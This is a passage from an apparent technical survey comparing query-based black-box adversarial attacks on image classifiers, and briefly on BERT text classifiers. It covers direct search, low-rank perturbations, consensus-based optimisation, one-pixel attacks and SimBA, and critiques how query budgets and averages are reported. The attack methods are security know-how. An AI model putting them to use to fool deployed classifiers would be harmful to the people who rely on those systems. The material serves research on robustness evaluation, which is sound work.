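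Choosing a logarithmic scale still leaves the range and spacing open. In the example, dropping the 100-query point gives B a lead of 80% to 62.5%. If both curves are straight lines between the three points on a logarithmic axis, A's lead shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer. Anyone who has seen the curves can therefore pick a reasonable-looking grid that favours either method. Shukla and colleagues took their 200-query comparison from curves they had already plotted, but they also showed the curves up to budgets where their method lost, so readers can see where they cross. Fixing the grid before the runs prevents this kind of selection, and publishing the full curves lets readers compare the methods at other budgets.

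### Stopping early and planning for the budget

One run of 10,000 queries gives the success rate for every smaller budget, provided the attack behaves the same way whatever the budget. With fixed settings, NES, CMA-ES and bandits make the same first 1,000 queries whether the limit is 1,000 or 10,000. Expected improvement also ignores the remaining budget, since it scores each query as if it were the last.

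The Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the planned budget, so stopping a long run early can understate how well the attack does with a smaller budget. On a 224×224 image with the usual starting size, a run planned for 10,000 queries is still using squares 18 pixels wide just before query 1,000, while a run planned for 1,000 queries is down to 3 pixels by then.

Fixed settings can also favour a particular budget. NES with batches of 100 makes sense for 10,000 queries but not for 200. Shukla and colleagues tuned their grid size on separate validation images but did not retune the competing attacks, so some of their lead at 200 queries may come from choosing settings for a small budget. Retuning each competing attack for 200 queries would show how much.

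The right test depends on whether the query budget is known in advance. If it is, the evaluator should run every attack with settings chosen for that budget. If the attacker could lose access at any moment, for instance because the service suspends the account, the curve from one long run is more realistic. Separate runs at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries use at most 11,100 queries per image, 11% more than the longest run alone. Separate runs at evenly spaced budgets of 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 take up to 25,000. Separate runs can also produce a success rate that falls as the budget grows, so evaluators should label each plot as showing either separate runs or one long run.

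## Direct search in random subspaces and low-rank perturbations

Bayesian optimisation uses computing time to build a model that saves queries. Direct search builds no model and only compares the losses at nearby points. Royer counts Parsimonious and the Square Attack as direct searches over a finite set of choices. General-purpose direct search, which moves through a continuous space with an adjustable step, has rarely been used in attacks because it scales badly with the number of variables, n. Royer and several co-authors have tried to fix this with random directions and with low-rank perturbations.

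### Polling and the cosine measure

Take a current image z, a step size α and a set D of directions of length 1. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Query z + αd for the directions d in D.
2. If one of these points raises the loss by more than ηα², where η is a small constant, move there and double α.
3. If none does, stay at z and halve α.

The Square Attack and the (1+1) strategy have no such threshold and accept any improvement. The threshold matters for the theory because it ensures that each move gains at least ηα². Since the total possible gain is limited, the steps must eventually shrink to zero. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes opportunistic polling, which stops at the first direction that works, from complete polling, which tries them all. Under either rule, a failed poll uses one query for every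 direction in D.

The directions must cover the whole space. D is a positive spanning set if every vector is a sum of directions in D, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. At least one direction then makes an angle of less than 90° with the gradient, wherever the gradient points. The cosine measure shows how good that direction is in the worst case:

cm(D) = min over v of max over d in D of dᵀv / (‖d‖·‖v‖).

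Here v stands for a possible gradient. For the directions up, down, left and right in the plane, the worst gradient is diagonal. It lies 45° from the nearest direction, so the cosine measure is 0.71. In n dimensions, the 2n directions along and against each coordinate have a cosine measure of 1/√n. For a 32×32 colour image, n is 3,072 and the cosine measure is 0.018, an angle of 89°. A failed poll of these directions takes 6,144 queries, as many as estimating the full gradient by central differences, and the attacker learns only that the step was too long.

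### From n² to n

Theorists measure direct search by the number of queries it needs to bring the gradient norm below a tolerance ε_g. A step of size α along the best direction raises the loss by at least ακg − Mα²/2, where κ is the cosine measure, g is the current gradient norm and M is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. A poll can therefore fail only if α is at least κg/(η + M/2).

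While g is above ε_g, the step size stays above some multiple of κε_g, so each successful step gains at least some multiple of κ²ε_g². The total gain is limited, which caps the number of successful steps at the order of 1/(κ²ε_g²). The number of failures has the same order, because apart from a few early ones each halving must undo a doubling. With up to |D| queries per iteration, the total is of order

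|D| / (κ²·ε_g²).

For the 2n coordinate directions, this bound is 2n²/ε_g². A set of n + 1 equally spaced directions needs about half as many function evaluations per failed poll, but its cosine measure is only 1/n, so the bound grows with n³. Roberts and Royer (2022) note in *Direct search based on probabilistic descent in reduced spaces* that no deterministic choice of positive spanning set can improve on n² without further information about the function.

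The bound has a factor of n² because the polling directions must cover every possible gradient, although only one gradient matters at each point. Suppose the attacker polls only a random direction and its opposite. One of the two almost always points uphill, and in high dimensions its cosine with the gradient is at least 0.67/√n half of the time. That is close to what the coordinate directions guarantee, but it takes two queries instead of 2n. The bound falls to order n/ε_g² and holds with high probability.

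Roberts and Royer generalised this to random subspaces. At each iteration, their method draws an r-dimensional subspace and polls a positive spanning set inside it. The bound is of order n/ε_g² for any fixed r, but larger subspaces have no clear advantage. The part of the gradient inside the subspace has about √(r/n) of its full length, and the 2r coordinate directions in the subspace have a cosine measure of 1/√r. The product of these two factors is about 1/√n for any r, but a failed poll uses 2r queries.

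Roberts and Royer's experiments agree with this. They tested subspaces of one to five dimensions on 90 standard problems with 25 to 120 variables and 28 with 1,000 to 5,000, none of which was an attack on a classifier. The smallest subspaces did best on both sets, and one-dimensional random search clearly beat deterministic polling.

Random polling can fail if it draws too few directions for its step-size rule. When α is very small, a random direction raises the loss about half of the time, so m independent directions all fail with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Suppose the step grows by a factor γ after a success and shrinks by a factor θ after a failure. It tends to recover from small values only if

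(1 − 2⁻ᵐ)·log γ > 2⁻ᵐ·log(1/θ).

The step size can shrink to nothing while the search is still far from the optimum if failures shrink it too much relative to how much successes grow it. *Non-convergence Analysis of Probabilistic Direct Search* (2026) illustrates this on a simple bowl-shaped function of two variables, with two random directions per iteration. The step is multiplied by γ = 3/2 after a success and by θ = 1/4 after a failure. Many of the 10,000 runs ended far from the minimum. Doubling and halving the step is safe with two directions but not with one. The (1+1) strategy that Meunier and colleagues used is also safe with one direction, because it shrinks the step by a factor of only 2^(1/4) after a failure.

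### Why linear growth is still too much

On a smooth function of n variables, the best step along a random line gains on average 1/n as much as the best step along the gradient. Matching one gradient step therefore takes about n random polls of one or two queries each, where n is 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image and 150,528 for a 224×224 one. This is about as many queries as central differences need, and too many for large images.

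Roberts and Royer allowed 10(n + 1) queries on their larger problems. The same rule would allow about 1.5 million queries on a 224×224 image, 150 times the standard attack budget. In March 2026, Royer concluded that random subspaces help on standard test problems but are not enough for adversarial attacks.

Yet some attacks on small images succeed within a hundred queries. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that such an attack essentially confines the perturbation to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image, and they study when such subspaces contain adversarial perturbations. A linear loss gives a rough idea. Let ρ be the ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. Inside a random subspace of k dimensions, the attacker can use only √(k/n) of the gradient, so a perturbation of length ε reaches the boundary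 if

k ≥ n·(ρ/ε)².

If ε is ten times ρ, the attacker needs about 31 dimensions on the small image and 1,500 on the large one. If ε is only twice ρ, the attacker needs 768 and about 37,600. The number of dimensions grows linearly with n in both cases, but a loose limit keeps it manageable on small images.

The bounds also concern reaching a small gradient, while the attacker needs a wrong class. A model with masked gradients may meet the gradient tolerance at the clean image. The bounds assume an unconstrained search too, but the attacker must stay inside the ℓ∞ box. At a corner of the box, a random direction stays inside with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the attacker has to clip nearly every trial point, which changes the direction of the step. *Polling Set Construction and Worst-Case Complexity for Direct Search* (Roberts and Royer, 2026) analyses direct search under polyhedral constraints, which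 include this box.

### Curved search spaces

Another way to reduce n is to search only a set of perturbations with a useful structure. Some of these sets are curved, such as the sphere of perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of exactly ε, and a straight step from a point on the sphere leaves it. Direct search can handle smooth curved sets, called Riemannian manifolds, by polling in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the set at the current point. A retraction then maps each trial point back onto the set before the query.

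Cavarretta, Goyens and colleagues (2025) proved a bound of the same form as before in *Complexity guarantees and polling strategies for Riemannian direct-search methods*, but with the directions and the cosine measure taken in the tangent space. With coordinate directions, the bound is of order m²/ε_g², where m is the dimension of the manifold and can be much smaller than n.

They compared two ways to choose the directions. Projected directions start as a positive spanning set of the whole space, which the method projects onto the tangent space. Intrinsic directions come from a basis of the tangent space itself, so there are fewer of them. On a sphere, the factor in the bound is 2n(n − 1) for projected coordinate directions and 2(n − 1)² for intrinsic ones, a difference of only 0.03% for a CIFAR-10 image. The choice matters more when the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around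 it. In Royer's June 2026 talk on this work, intrinsic directions did better on 100 problems involving pairs of 5×5 rotation matrices, which form a 20-dimensional set in a 50-dimensional space.

Low-rank matrices are a similar case. The 32×32 matrices of rank 3 form a manifold of dimension 183 in a space of dimension 1,024. Restricting each of the three colour channels to rank 3 reduces m from 3,072 to 549, which divides the factor m² by about 31.

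### Low-rank perturbations

A perturbation of one colour channel is a matrix. A matrix of rank at most r is a sum of r patterns, each the product of a column of numbers u and a row of numbers vᵀ:

δ = u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ = UVᵀ.

Projected gradient descent tends to produce perturbations that are close to low rank, so *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova et al., 2024) runs it directly on the factors U and V. This attack needs gradients, but low-rank structure also appears in query attacks. Within each colour channel, the vertical stripes that start the Square Attack have rank one, as does any single-coloured square. A k×k grid of single-coloured tiles has rank at most k. Low-rank search keeps the patterns similarly simple but lets the attacker learn their shapes.

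Low-rank perturbations suit an ℓ2 limit better than an ℓ∞ limit, because scaling down a whole perturbation to meet an ℓ2 limit leaves its rank unchanged, while clipping individual pixels to meet an ℓ∞ limit can raise it. Royer's formulation limits either the ℓ2 norm or the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

### The March 2026 experiment

Royer presented an experiment that replaced the gradient steps on U and V with four query methods:

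- Deterministic direct search polls a fixed set of directions, so its queries per iteration grow with the number of entries in U and V.
- One-dimensional random direct search polls along a single random line.
- Rank-dimensional random direct search polls in a random subspace of r dimensions, where r is the rank of the perturbation.
- The gradient-free method measures the slope along a random line with two queries and always takes a step in proportion to it, much like NES with a single mirrored pair.

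Royer attacked a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust classifiers. The attacks used 75 images and ranks 3, 9, 16 and 32, with 30,720 queries per image. This is about three times the standard budget, and allows ten gradient steps if each gradient is estimated with one query per input value, or five with central differences. An attack counted as successful when the loss reached a target value.

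Deterministic search did well at small rank, and the random variants did better as the rank grew. Judging by the scale of the plots, the best method solved about half of the problems at rank 3 and around 40% at the higher ranks.

The order probably changes because of how many full polls the query budget allows. The table shows this number, assuming that each colour channel has its own U and V and that each poll tries every direction and its opposite.

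| Rank | Entries in U and V | Deterministic | Rank-dimensional random | One-dimensional random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 576 | 26 | 5,120 | 15,360 |
| 9 | 1,728 | 8 | 1,706 | 15,360 |
| 16 | 3,072 | 5 | 960 | 15,360 |
| 32 | 6,144 | 2 | 480 | 15,360 |

At rank 3, deterministic search can fail many times and still adjust its step size, but at rank 32 it can fail only twice. Rank 32, the highest setting, does not restrict the perturbation, because no 32×32 matrix has a higher rank. It also uses twice as many variables as the image has values.

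All four methods searched over the factors U and V, which form an ordinary flat space. The experiment therefore tests direct search with a low-rank parametrisation and gives no evidence about the method for curved spaces.

It is also weak evidence about attacks. With 75 images, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so small gaps between the methods could be due to chance. An image can reach the target loss and still be classified correctly, and if the target depended on the best loss found at each rank, success rates at different ranks are not comparable. The experiment used only one network, and Royer gave its architecture but not how it was trained. RobustBench includes both ordinary and adversarially trained networks of this type, which differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

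Most importantly, Royer did not run the Square Attack, CMA-ES or the finite-difference gradient attack that set the budget. Krone and colleagues' Square Attack needed far fewer queries on CIFAR-10. The norm and the network differ too much for a direct comparison, but anyone proposing a method that needs thousands of queries has to show that its task is harder.

The experiment has been reported only in slides. Royer's September 2026 publication list included the work on curved spaces but no paper on these attacks. In a May 2026 talk, Cavarretta announced black-box attacks on standard networks as an application of the curved-space method. In a June talk, Royer listed random variants and larger problems as next steps.

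*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) tests the value of low rank more directly, by restricting the random vectors in existing query attacks to a low-rank subspace and comparing each attack with its original version. The restricted attacks succeeded more often and used fewer queries in both score-based and label-only settings. However, the attacker builds the subspace beforehand from a reference model and auxiliary data. Part of the gain may therefore come from information about the target from the reference model, as in Cheng and colleagues' Bayesian attack, and an attacker who has only queries could not rely on that part.

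## One set of optimisers in five search spaces: consensus-based optimisation against NES, CMA-ES and random search

Most of the attacks compared so far differed in both optimiser and search space. Roith and colleagues (June 2025, latest version September 2026) made the two effects easier to separate by running the same three optimisers in five search spaces: image pixels, coarse grids, single pixels, frequencies and squares. The optimisers were consensus-based optimisation (CBO), a variant called consensus hopping, and the natural evolution strategy (NES). CBO used the fewest queries of the three on easy tasks but often lost on harder ones. Changing the search space could matter more than changing the optimiser.

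### How consensus-based optimisation searches

CBO moves a group of particles, each of which is a candidate perturbation. At every step it computes a consensus point, an average that gives more weight to particles with a higher loss:

c = Σₙ exp(α·Lₙ)·zₙ / Σₙ exp(α·Lₙ).

Here zₙ is a particle, Lₙ is its loss, and α sets how strongly the loss counts. Suppose three particles have losses of −1, −0.5 and 0. With α = 1, the best one gets about half of the weight. With α = 10, it gets 99%. Each particle then moves towards c and receives some noise:

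zₙ ← zₙ − τ·(zₙ − c) + √τ·σ·(zₙ − c)·ξₙ.

The vector ξₙ holds independent standard normal numbers, and the last product is elementwise, so the noise in each coordinate is proportional to the particle's distance from c in that coordinate. The search is wide while the particles are far apart and narrows as they gather. An older version scales the noise in every coordinate by the particle's total distance from c. On a CIFAR-10 image, such noise would be about 55 (√3,072) times as long as that distance, so the particles would scatter unless σ were tiny.

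Roith and colleagues used 50 particles, τ = 1.3 and σ = 1. Because τ is above 1, a particle overshoots the consensus point. If that point stayed still, the particle's distance from it in any one coordinate would typically shrink by more than a third per step, but about one time in eleven it would more than double. To save queries, they evaluated only 10 of the 50 particles at each step. A budget of 10,000 queries allows 1,000 steps of CBO, compared with 196 steps of NES at 51 queries each.

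Mathematicians like CBO because they can prove that it finds the global optimum under fairly mild conditions. However, the proofs assume very many particles, and the error bounds can grow exponentially with the dimension, so they guarantee little for 50 particles in thousands of dimensions. With few particles, the search can stop at a poor point, because the noise falls to zero once all the particles sit in the same place. *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies* (Fornasier, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and proposes noise of a fixed size as the remedy.

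### Why consensus hopping resembles NES

Consensus hopping also uses noise of a fixed size, s, and its particles jump all the way to the consensus point at every step. The new particles are c + s·ξₙ, and the consensus point moves by

s · Σₙ wₙ·ξₙ, where wₙ = exp(α·Lₙ) / Σₖ exp(α·Lₖ).

When s is small, the loss near c is roughly linear, so a particle's weight is roughly proportional to 1 + α·s·gᵀξₙ, where g is the gradient. The constant 1 contributes nothing on average because ξₙ is equally likely to point in opposite directions, so the average move is α·s²·g, a gradient step. NES weights each ξₙ by the loss itself instead of its exponential, and also takes a step proportional to g. Roith and colleagues prove that, with infinitely many samples and a smooth loss, the two methods follow the gradient with errors of the same order. They leave the finite-sample case open.

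In Roith and colleagues' experiments, NES and consensus hopping performed almost identically. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 took a mean of 1,823 queries with NES and 1,833 with consensus hopping. But the settings made a close match likely. With s = 0.001 and α = 10, the exponential is nearly linear over the range of the samples. They also rescaled every gradient estimate to length 1, which removes any difference in size between the two methods' estimates. A larger s or α would be a stricter test of how similar the methods are.

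### Image pixels and coarse grids

In the simplest test, Roith and colleagues let the optimisers change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image directly. On ImageNet, the optimisers searched a coarse grid of tiles instead. All attacks had a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, except the targeted ImageNet attacks, which had 100,000 queries. The reported means and medians cover only successful attacks.

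| Task | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries | All-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | CBO | 0.0% | 494 | 310 | 494 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Diagonal CMA-ES | 0.0% | 840 | 645 | 840 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | NES | 0.0% | 1,823 | 1,786 | 1,823 |
| InceptionV3, untargeted | CBO | 1.5% | 417 | 120 | 561 |
| InceptionV3, untargeted | NES | 1.6% | 1,388 | 1,072 | 1,510 |
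| InceptionV3, targeted | CBO | 3.5% | 14,478 | 7,800 | 17,471 |
| InceptionV3, targeted | NES | 1.7% | 10,164 | 7,651 | 11,691 |
| VGG-16, targeted | CBO | 0.2% | 3,591 | 2,239 | 3,783 |
| VGG-16, targeted | NES | 0.1% | 4,662 | 4,234 | 4,758 |

The published all-run averages for the targeted ImageNet attacks are too low for the stated failure rates, so the averages here are recalculated from the other columns.

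On CIFAR-10, CBO needed about a quarter of the queries that NES did. Much of this gap probably arises because a CBO step uses 10 queries and an NES step uses 51. The median attack took a similar number of steps with each, 31 with CBO and 35 with NES. Nobody has run NES with batches of 10 on this task, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the consensus idea. The CIFAR-10 test also omits the Square Attack. In the comparison by Ughi and colleagues, that attack succeeded in 97% of targeted attacks on a ResNet50 within 1,000 queries at the same ε.

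In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, CBO can succeed by chance when its initial random noise happens to fool the classifier. Its successful attacks on VGG-16 took a median of 10 queries, a single batch, so at least half of them succeeded before feedback from the classifier could guide the search much. NES starts from the clean image, so it can't succeed this way.

Roith and colleagues also conclude that CBO beats CMA-ES in the untargeted attacks, but they ran CBO with a margin loss and took the CMA-ES results from Meunier and colleagues' experiments with cross-entropy. CBO's average of 561 queries over all runs on InceptionV3 is no better than Meunier and colleagues' results with a margin loss, which were about 550 for CMA-ES and 460 for the Cauchy (1+1) strategy. The two studies differ in the networks' input sizes and the exact form of the margin, so the comparison isn't clean, but it leaves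 little reason to think that CBO is ahead.

### Where CBO loses its advantage

In targeted attacks, CBO did clearly worse than NES on InceptionV3 but better on VGG-16. On ResNet-50, CBO's median query count was lower than that of NES (3,730 against 5,305), but its mean was higher (6,321 against 5,931). Targeting alone therefore doesn't explain CBO's poor result on InceptionV3. CBO needs few queries on many images but very many on the difficult ones, and InceptionV3 has more difficult images.

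Roith and colleagues suggest that the averaging is the cause. A weighted average of points inside the box is also inside it, whereas successful targeted perturbations tend to lie at its edge. If half of the weight is on particles with +ε at some tile and half on particles with −ε, the consensus point has no change at that tile. In a toy problem with two input variables, their CBO run did not reach a small region of successful points at the boundary, but NES did.

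The early collapse that Fornasier and colleagues describe would produce the same symptom, and so would the small batches. The median targeted attack on InceptionV3 took 780 steps with CBO and 150 with NES, which suggests that averages over 10 particles become too noisy when the attacker needs precision. The settings also favoured NES. Most of its settings came from Ilyas and colleagues, who had developed them in targeted attacks on InceptionV3 at the same ε, while CBO kept its settings from the easier tasks. Varying the batch size, the noise and the settings one at a time would separate these explanations, but no one has tried this.

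### One pixel

The one-pixel attack may change only a single pixel, but to any colour. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described each candidate by five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour, and searched with differential evolution. This method builds a new candidate from three members u, v and w of its population:

child = u + 0.5·(v − w).

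The child replaces its parent only if it scores better. The steps are differences between members, so they shrink as the population converges, much like CBO's noise. With 400 candidates and up to 100 generations, one attack could use about 40,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 16% of 150 ImageNet images against AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

Su and colleagues also tried random search, which gave random pixels random colours, on a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise and other alterations. Across three networks, differential evolution succeeded on 69%, 73% and 64% of images, and random search on 50%, 42% and 16%. The true gap is hard to judge because an image counted as a success for differential evolution if any of nine targeted attacks worked, and because the paper describes the random attack both as 100 tries per image and as using the same number of evaluations as differential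 evolution.

Roith and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 queries per image for InceptionV3 and 40,000 for AlexNet. The means again cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success, InceptionV3 | Mean queries | Success, AlexNet | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 7.5% | 1,131 | 15.0% | 3,475 |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 1,367 | 15.4% | 3,871 |
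| Cauchy (1+1) | 4.3% | 32 | 5.9% | 561 |
| NES | 2.5% | 1,543 | 1.7% | 1,417 |

CBO and differential evolution perform equally well, since differences of 0.4 points could easily arise by chance with 1,000 images. In the original experiment on AlexNet, differential evolution averaged 25,600 queries instead of 3,871. Su and colleagues continued each run until the true class had a probability below 5%, which can be long after the label has changed, so the two counts measure different things.

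NES does poorly partly because of its settings. Positions run from 0 to 1 across an image 224 pixels wide, so noise with σ = 0.001 moves the position by only about a fifth of a pixel. Most samples therefore land on the starting pixel and give NES almost no information about which way to move.

A random baseline would help here too. If each colour channel can take only its two extreme values, there are 8 × 224², or about 401,000, possible one-pixel changes. A budget of 10,000 queries would cover 2.5% of them. Roith and colleagues say that trying every change is better once the budget exceeds about 401,000 queries, but they did not run random search with 10,000.

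### SimBA and the frequency space

SimBA, short for simple black-box attack, tries one direction at a time. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, start with a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 and proceed as follows:

1. Draw an unused direction at random and query the image after a step of 0.2 along it.
2. Keep the step if the probability of the true class falls.
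3. Otherwise query the opposite step, and keep that if it helps. If neither helps, drop the direction.

This is a minimal form of direct search, with no full poll and a fixed step size. Each update took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. Because the directions are perpendicular, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 0.2·√T after T accepted steps.

The directions can be single pixel values or cosine waves. The discrete cosine transform writes an image as a sum of such waves, and Guo and colleagues started with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. On ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the true class for 98% of these waves, but for only 73% of single pixel values. Untargeted attacks took a median of 582 queries with waves and 944 with pixels. Restricting the search to low frequencies speeds up most attacks but excludes some solutions. In targeted attacks,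 the wave version still failed on a few per cent of images after as many as 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

Roith and colleagues had CBO and NES search low-frequency coefficients, with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 and 10,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, CBO succeeded on 99.8% of images and averaged 193 queries over all runs, while NES succeeded on every image and averaged 314. On InceptionV3, CBO succeeded on only 19.6% of images, compared with 68.7% for NES.

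They then changed CBO's noise so that each particle moved along one wave at a time, as SimBA does. CBO's success rate tripled to 59.1%. SimBA reached 86.9% in their re-run, so they conclude that CBO still falls well short of it.

That last comparison isn't fair to CBO or NES, because SimBA had no ℓ2 limit. It would reach a size of 3.0 after 225 accepted steps, and its successful perturbations in the re-run had a mean size of 4.6. The modified CBO's figure isn't entirely reliable either, because its mean size is listed as 3.1, slightly above the supposed maximum.

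Roith and colleagues were also puzzled that they could not reproduce SimBA's published success rate of 97.8% and mean of 1,283 queries, which they list under InceptionV3. Guo and colleagues obtained those figures on ResNet-50 and found Inception v3 noticeably harder to attack. The difference in models may be enough to explain the mismatch.

### Averages that leave out the failures

The frequency attacks on InceptionV3 show how much the choice of average can matter. The last column is calculated from the others.

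| Attack | Success rate | Success-only average | All-run average | Expected running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 19.6% | 1,175 | 8,243 | about 42,000 |
| CBO, one wave at a time | 59.1% | 1,223 | 4,757 | about 8,000 |
| NES | 68.7% | 3,418 | 5,443 | about 7,900 |

Ordinary CBO looks almost three times as fast as NES when only successful runs are averaged, but this average leaves out the four fifths of the images on which CBO failed. Roith and colleagues report averages over both successful runs and all runs, and recommend the latter when success rates differ a lot.

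Guo and colleagues have good reason to prefer medians, since a few very long runs can dominate a mean, but a median over successful runs still leaves out the failures. A median over all runs includes them, and it is defined whenever at least half of the attacks succeed.

Let p be the success rate, m the success-only average and Q the query budget. The all-run average is

A = p·m + (1 − p)·Q,

and dividing it by the success rate gives the expected running time:

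E = A/p = m + Q·(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of failed runs per success. It is 4.1 for CBO, which adds about 41,000 queries per success, and 0.46 for NES, which adds about 4,600. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, derive the same formula for the expected number of queries when restarting an optimiser until it succeeds.

The two corrected measures can still rank methods differently. The modified CBO has a lower all-run average than NES but a slightly higher expected running time. The all-run average counts at most Q queries for a failed run and none after it, so a fast method can make up for a lower success rate. The expected running time keeps counting queries after a failure until a run succeeds. The all-run average is therefore the number of queries per image for an evaluator who works through a fixed set of images, while the expected running time is the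 number per misclassified image for an attacker who needs a certain number of them and doesn't mind which.

The expected running time can be badly wrong for an attacker who needs one particular image. The formula assumes that a restart has the same chance of success as any other run. That is doubtful when results are pooled over many images, because if an attack has failed after 10,000 queries, the image is probably hard and the next 10,000 will tend to fail too.

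Expected running time also depends heavily on when failed runs stop. In the one-pixel attacks on InceptionV3, the Cauchy (1+1) strategy averaged 32 queries on the 4.3% of images it solved, while CBO averaged 1,131 on its 7.5%. Their expected running times are about 223,000 and 124,000 queries, so CBO is well ahead on this measure, but nearly all of those queries came from runs that continued to the limit without success. At least nine in ten of the (1+1) strategy's successes must have come within 320 queries, since otherwise their average would be above 32. If every run had stopped there, its expected running time would have been under 8,300 queries. Half of CBO's successes came within 260 queries, so stopping its runs at that point would have brought its expected running time below 7,000.

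Hansen and colleagues warn that the expected running time is likely to be too pessimistic in this case, where the benchmark imposes the limit and fewer than half of the runs succeed. A full curve of success against queries would show when to stop each attack.

### Square-shaped moves

Roith and colleagues first turned the idea behind the Square Attack into an ordinary search space. Each perturbation consisted of 50 squares on a background of random vertical stripes. The optimiser chose the size and position of each square, 150 numbers in all, while the colours, drawn at the start, stayed fixed. The table below gives the untargeted results on InceptionV3 at ε = 0.05, with 10,000 queries per image. The last row is Andriushchenko and colleagues' result for the Square Attack.

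| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries | All-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, 50 squares | 29.6% | 3,267 | 3,979 | 5,256 |
| CBO, 50 squares | 20.9% | 380 | 20 | 2,388 |
| CBO, square-shaped noise | 1.2% | 227 | 30 | 344 |
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 226 |

The norm, limit, network and budget are the same as in the untargeted attacks on a coarse grid, so we can calculate the effect of the search space. Switching from the grid to the 50 squares multiplied the all-run average by 3.5 for NES and 4.3 for CBO. Switching from CBO to NES multiplied it by 2.7 on the grid and 2.2 on the squares, so the search space made more difference than the optimiser. The squares did worse even though they have fewer variables, only 150. For NES, part of the problem is again that σ = 0.001 shifts a square by a fifth of a pixel.

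In the third row, CBO searched the whole image, using random squares as noise, with sizes that followed the Square Attack's schedule. Failures fell from 20.9% to 1.2%, close to the Square Attack's 0.3%. Much of that attack's strength therefore seems to come from the moves it makes rather than its rule for accepting them, which agrees with the 1,000-pixel test by Ughi and colleagues.

However, the experiment changed more than the shape of the noise. The new squares could have new colours, their number had no fixed limit, and the noise no longer shrank as the particles gathered. Roith and colleagues also reduced the group from 50 particles to 10 and gave the best particles more weight. Any of these changes could account for some of the improvement.

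To check whether the consensus point still helped, they then switched off the drift towards it, and the attacks needed more queries. This is a weak test, because without the drift nothing rejects a bad square and the particles move at random. A harder test would compare CBO with ten independent Square Attacks that share the budget, because those keep a square only if it helps.

Averaging even weakens the squares, because wherever particles differ, the average perturbation is smaller than the full ε. Roith and colleagues found that the loss at the consensus point improved as α grew, which moves that point closer to the single best particle. In the limit of large α, CBO with square noise tries several random squares and continues from the best result, which is nearly what the Square Attack does.

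CBO's most competitive result against the Square Attack came from searching raw pixels rather than squares. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, with up to a million queries per image, CBO reduced accuracy to 88.53%, compared with 88.25% for the Square Attack.

### The same question for text classifiers

Attacks on text classifiers raise the same problem, because a new search method often comes with a new set of permitted word changes. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) held the permitted synonyms fixed and compared only the search methods. On movie reviews, with a BERT language model as the classifier, the success rates of ten methods ranged only from 17.0% to 21.8%. Changing the source of synonyms raised the success rate of the simplest greedy search from 20.6% to 78.6%. The best method also depended on the budget. On reviews, methods that replace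 words in order of importance did best at small budgets, but beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at once, overtook them at larger ones.

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, replied that simple heuristics suffice. Under the strictest of those rules, a word had on average 0.72 permitted substitutes, so there was little to search. Random substitution with repeated passes over the text succeeded on 17.3% of movie reviews with about 15 queries, whereas the best method, a particle swarm, reached 22.0% with about 2,500. Without the rules, repeated random substitution succeeded on 98.7% with 16 queries, and greedy search on all reviews with 1,112. The extra queries let greedy search change far fewer words, 9.2% compared with 37.5% for random substitution. Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the rules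 too strict to tell good search methods from bad ones.

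## Seven off-the-shelf metaheuristics, and how many images and seeds a comparison needs

Berger and colleagues doubted that attacks on text classifiers can separate good search methods from bad ones. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) are more hopeful about images. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, they propose attacks as a benchmark for general-purpose optimisers, because the usual test functions are few, old and mostly limited to 100 variables or fewer. Their August 2026 experiment ran seven optimisers from a public library, mealpy, with default settings. The winner depended on a penalty in the objective, and some of the gaps between optimisers amounted to only a few images.

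### Differential evolution and its self-adapting variants

Four of the seven are forms of differential evolution. The one-pixel attack used this method with the factor in its mutation step fixed at 0.5, but in general the factor is a setting, F. A crossover step can follow mutation, in which the child takes each coordinate from the mutated candidate with probability CR and from its parent otherwise. The child then competes with its parent as before.

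The user has to choose F, which sets the step length, and CR, which sets how many coordinates change at once. Good values differ between problems and between stages of a run, so three variants learn them during the search.

JADE draws a separate F and CR for every child, from distributions centred on two running averages. After each iteration it moves these averages towards the values that produced successful children. If c is a small constant, the average for CR becomes

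μ ← (1 − c)·μ + c·(mean CR of the successful children),

and F follows a similar rule that favours larger values. JADE also changes the mutation step, so that each candidate moves part of the way towards one of the best members of the population.

SHADE replaces the single pair of averages with a list of pairs from recent iterations and draws from a random entry, so one misleading iteration does less damage. SADE also learns which mutation formula to use. It starts with several and favours those that have produced more successful children.

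### The genetic algorithm, Grey Wolf and INFO

The genetic algorithm works much like GenAttack, but with a far larger population. INFO builds new candidates from weighted averages of population members and then searches near the best one.

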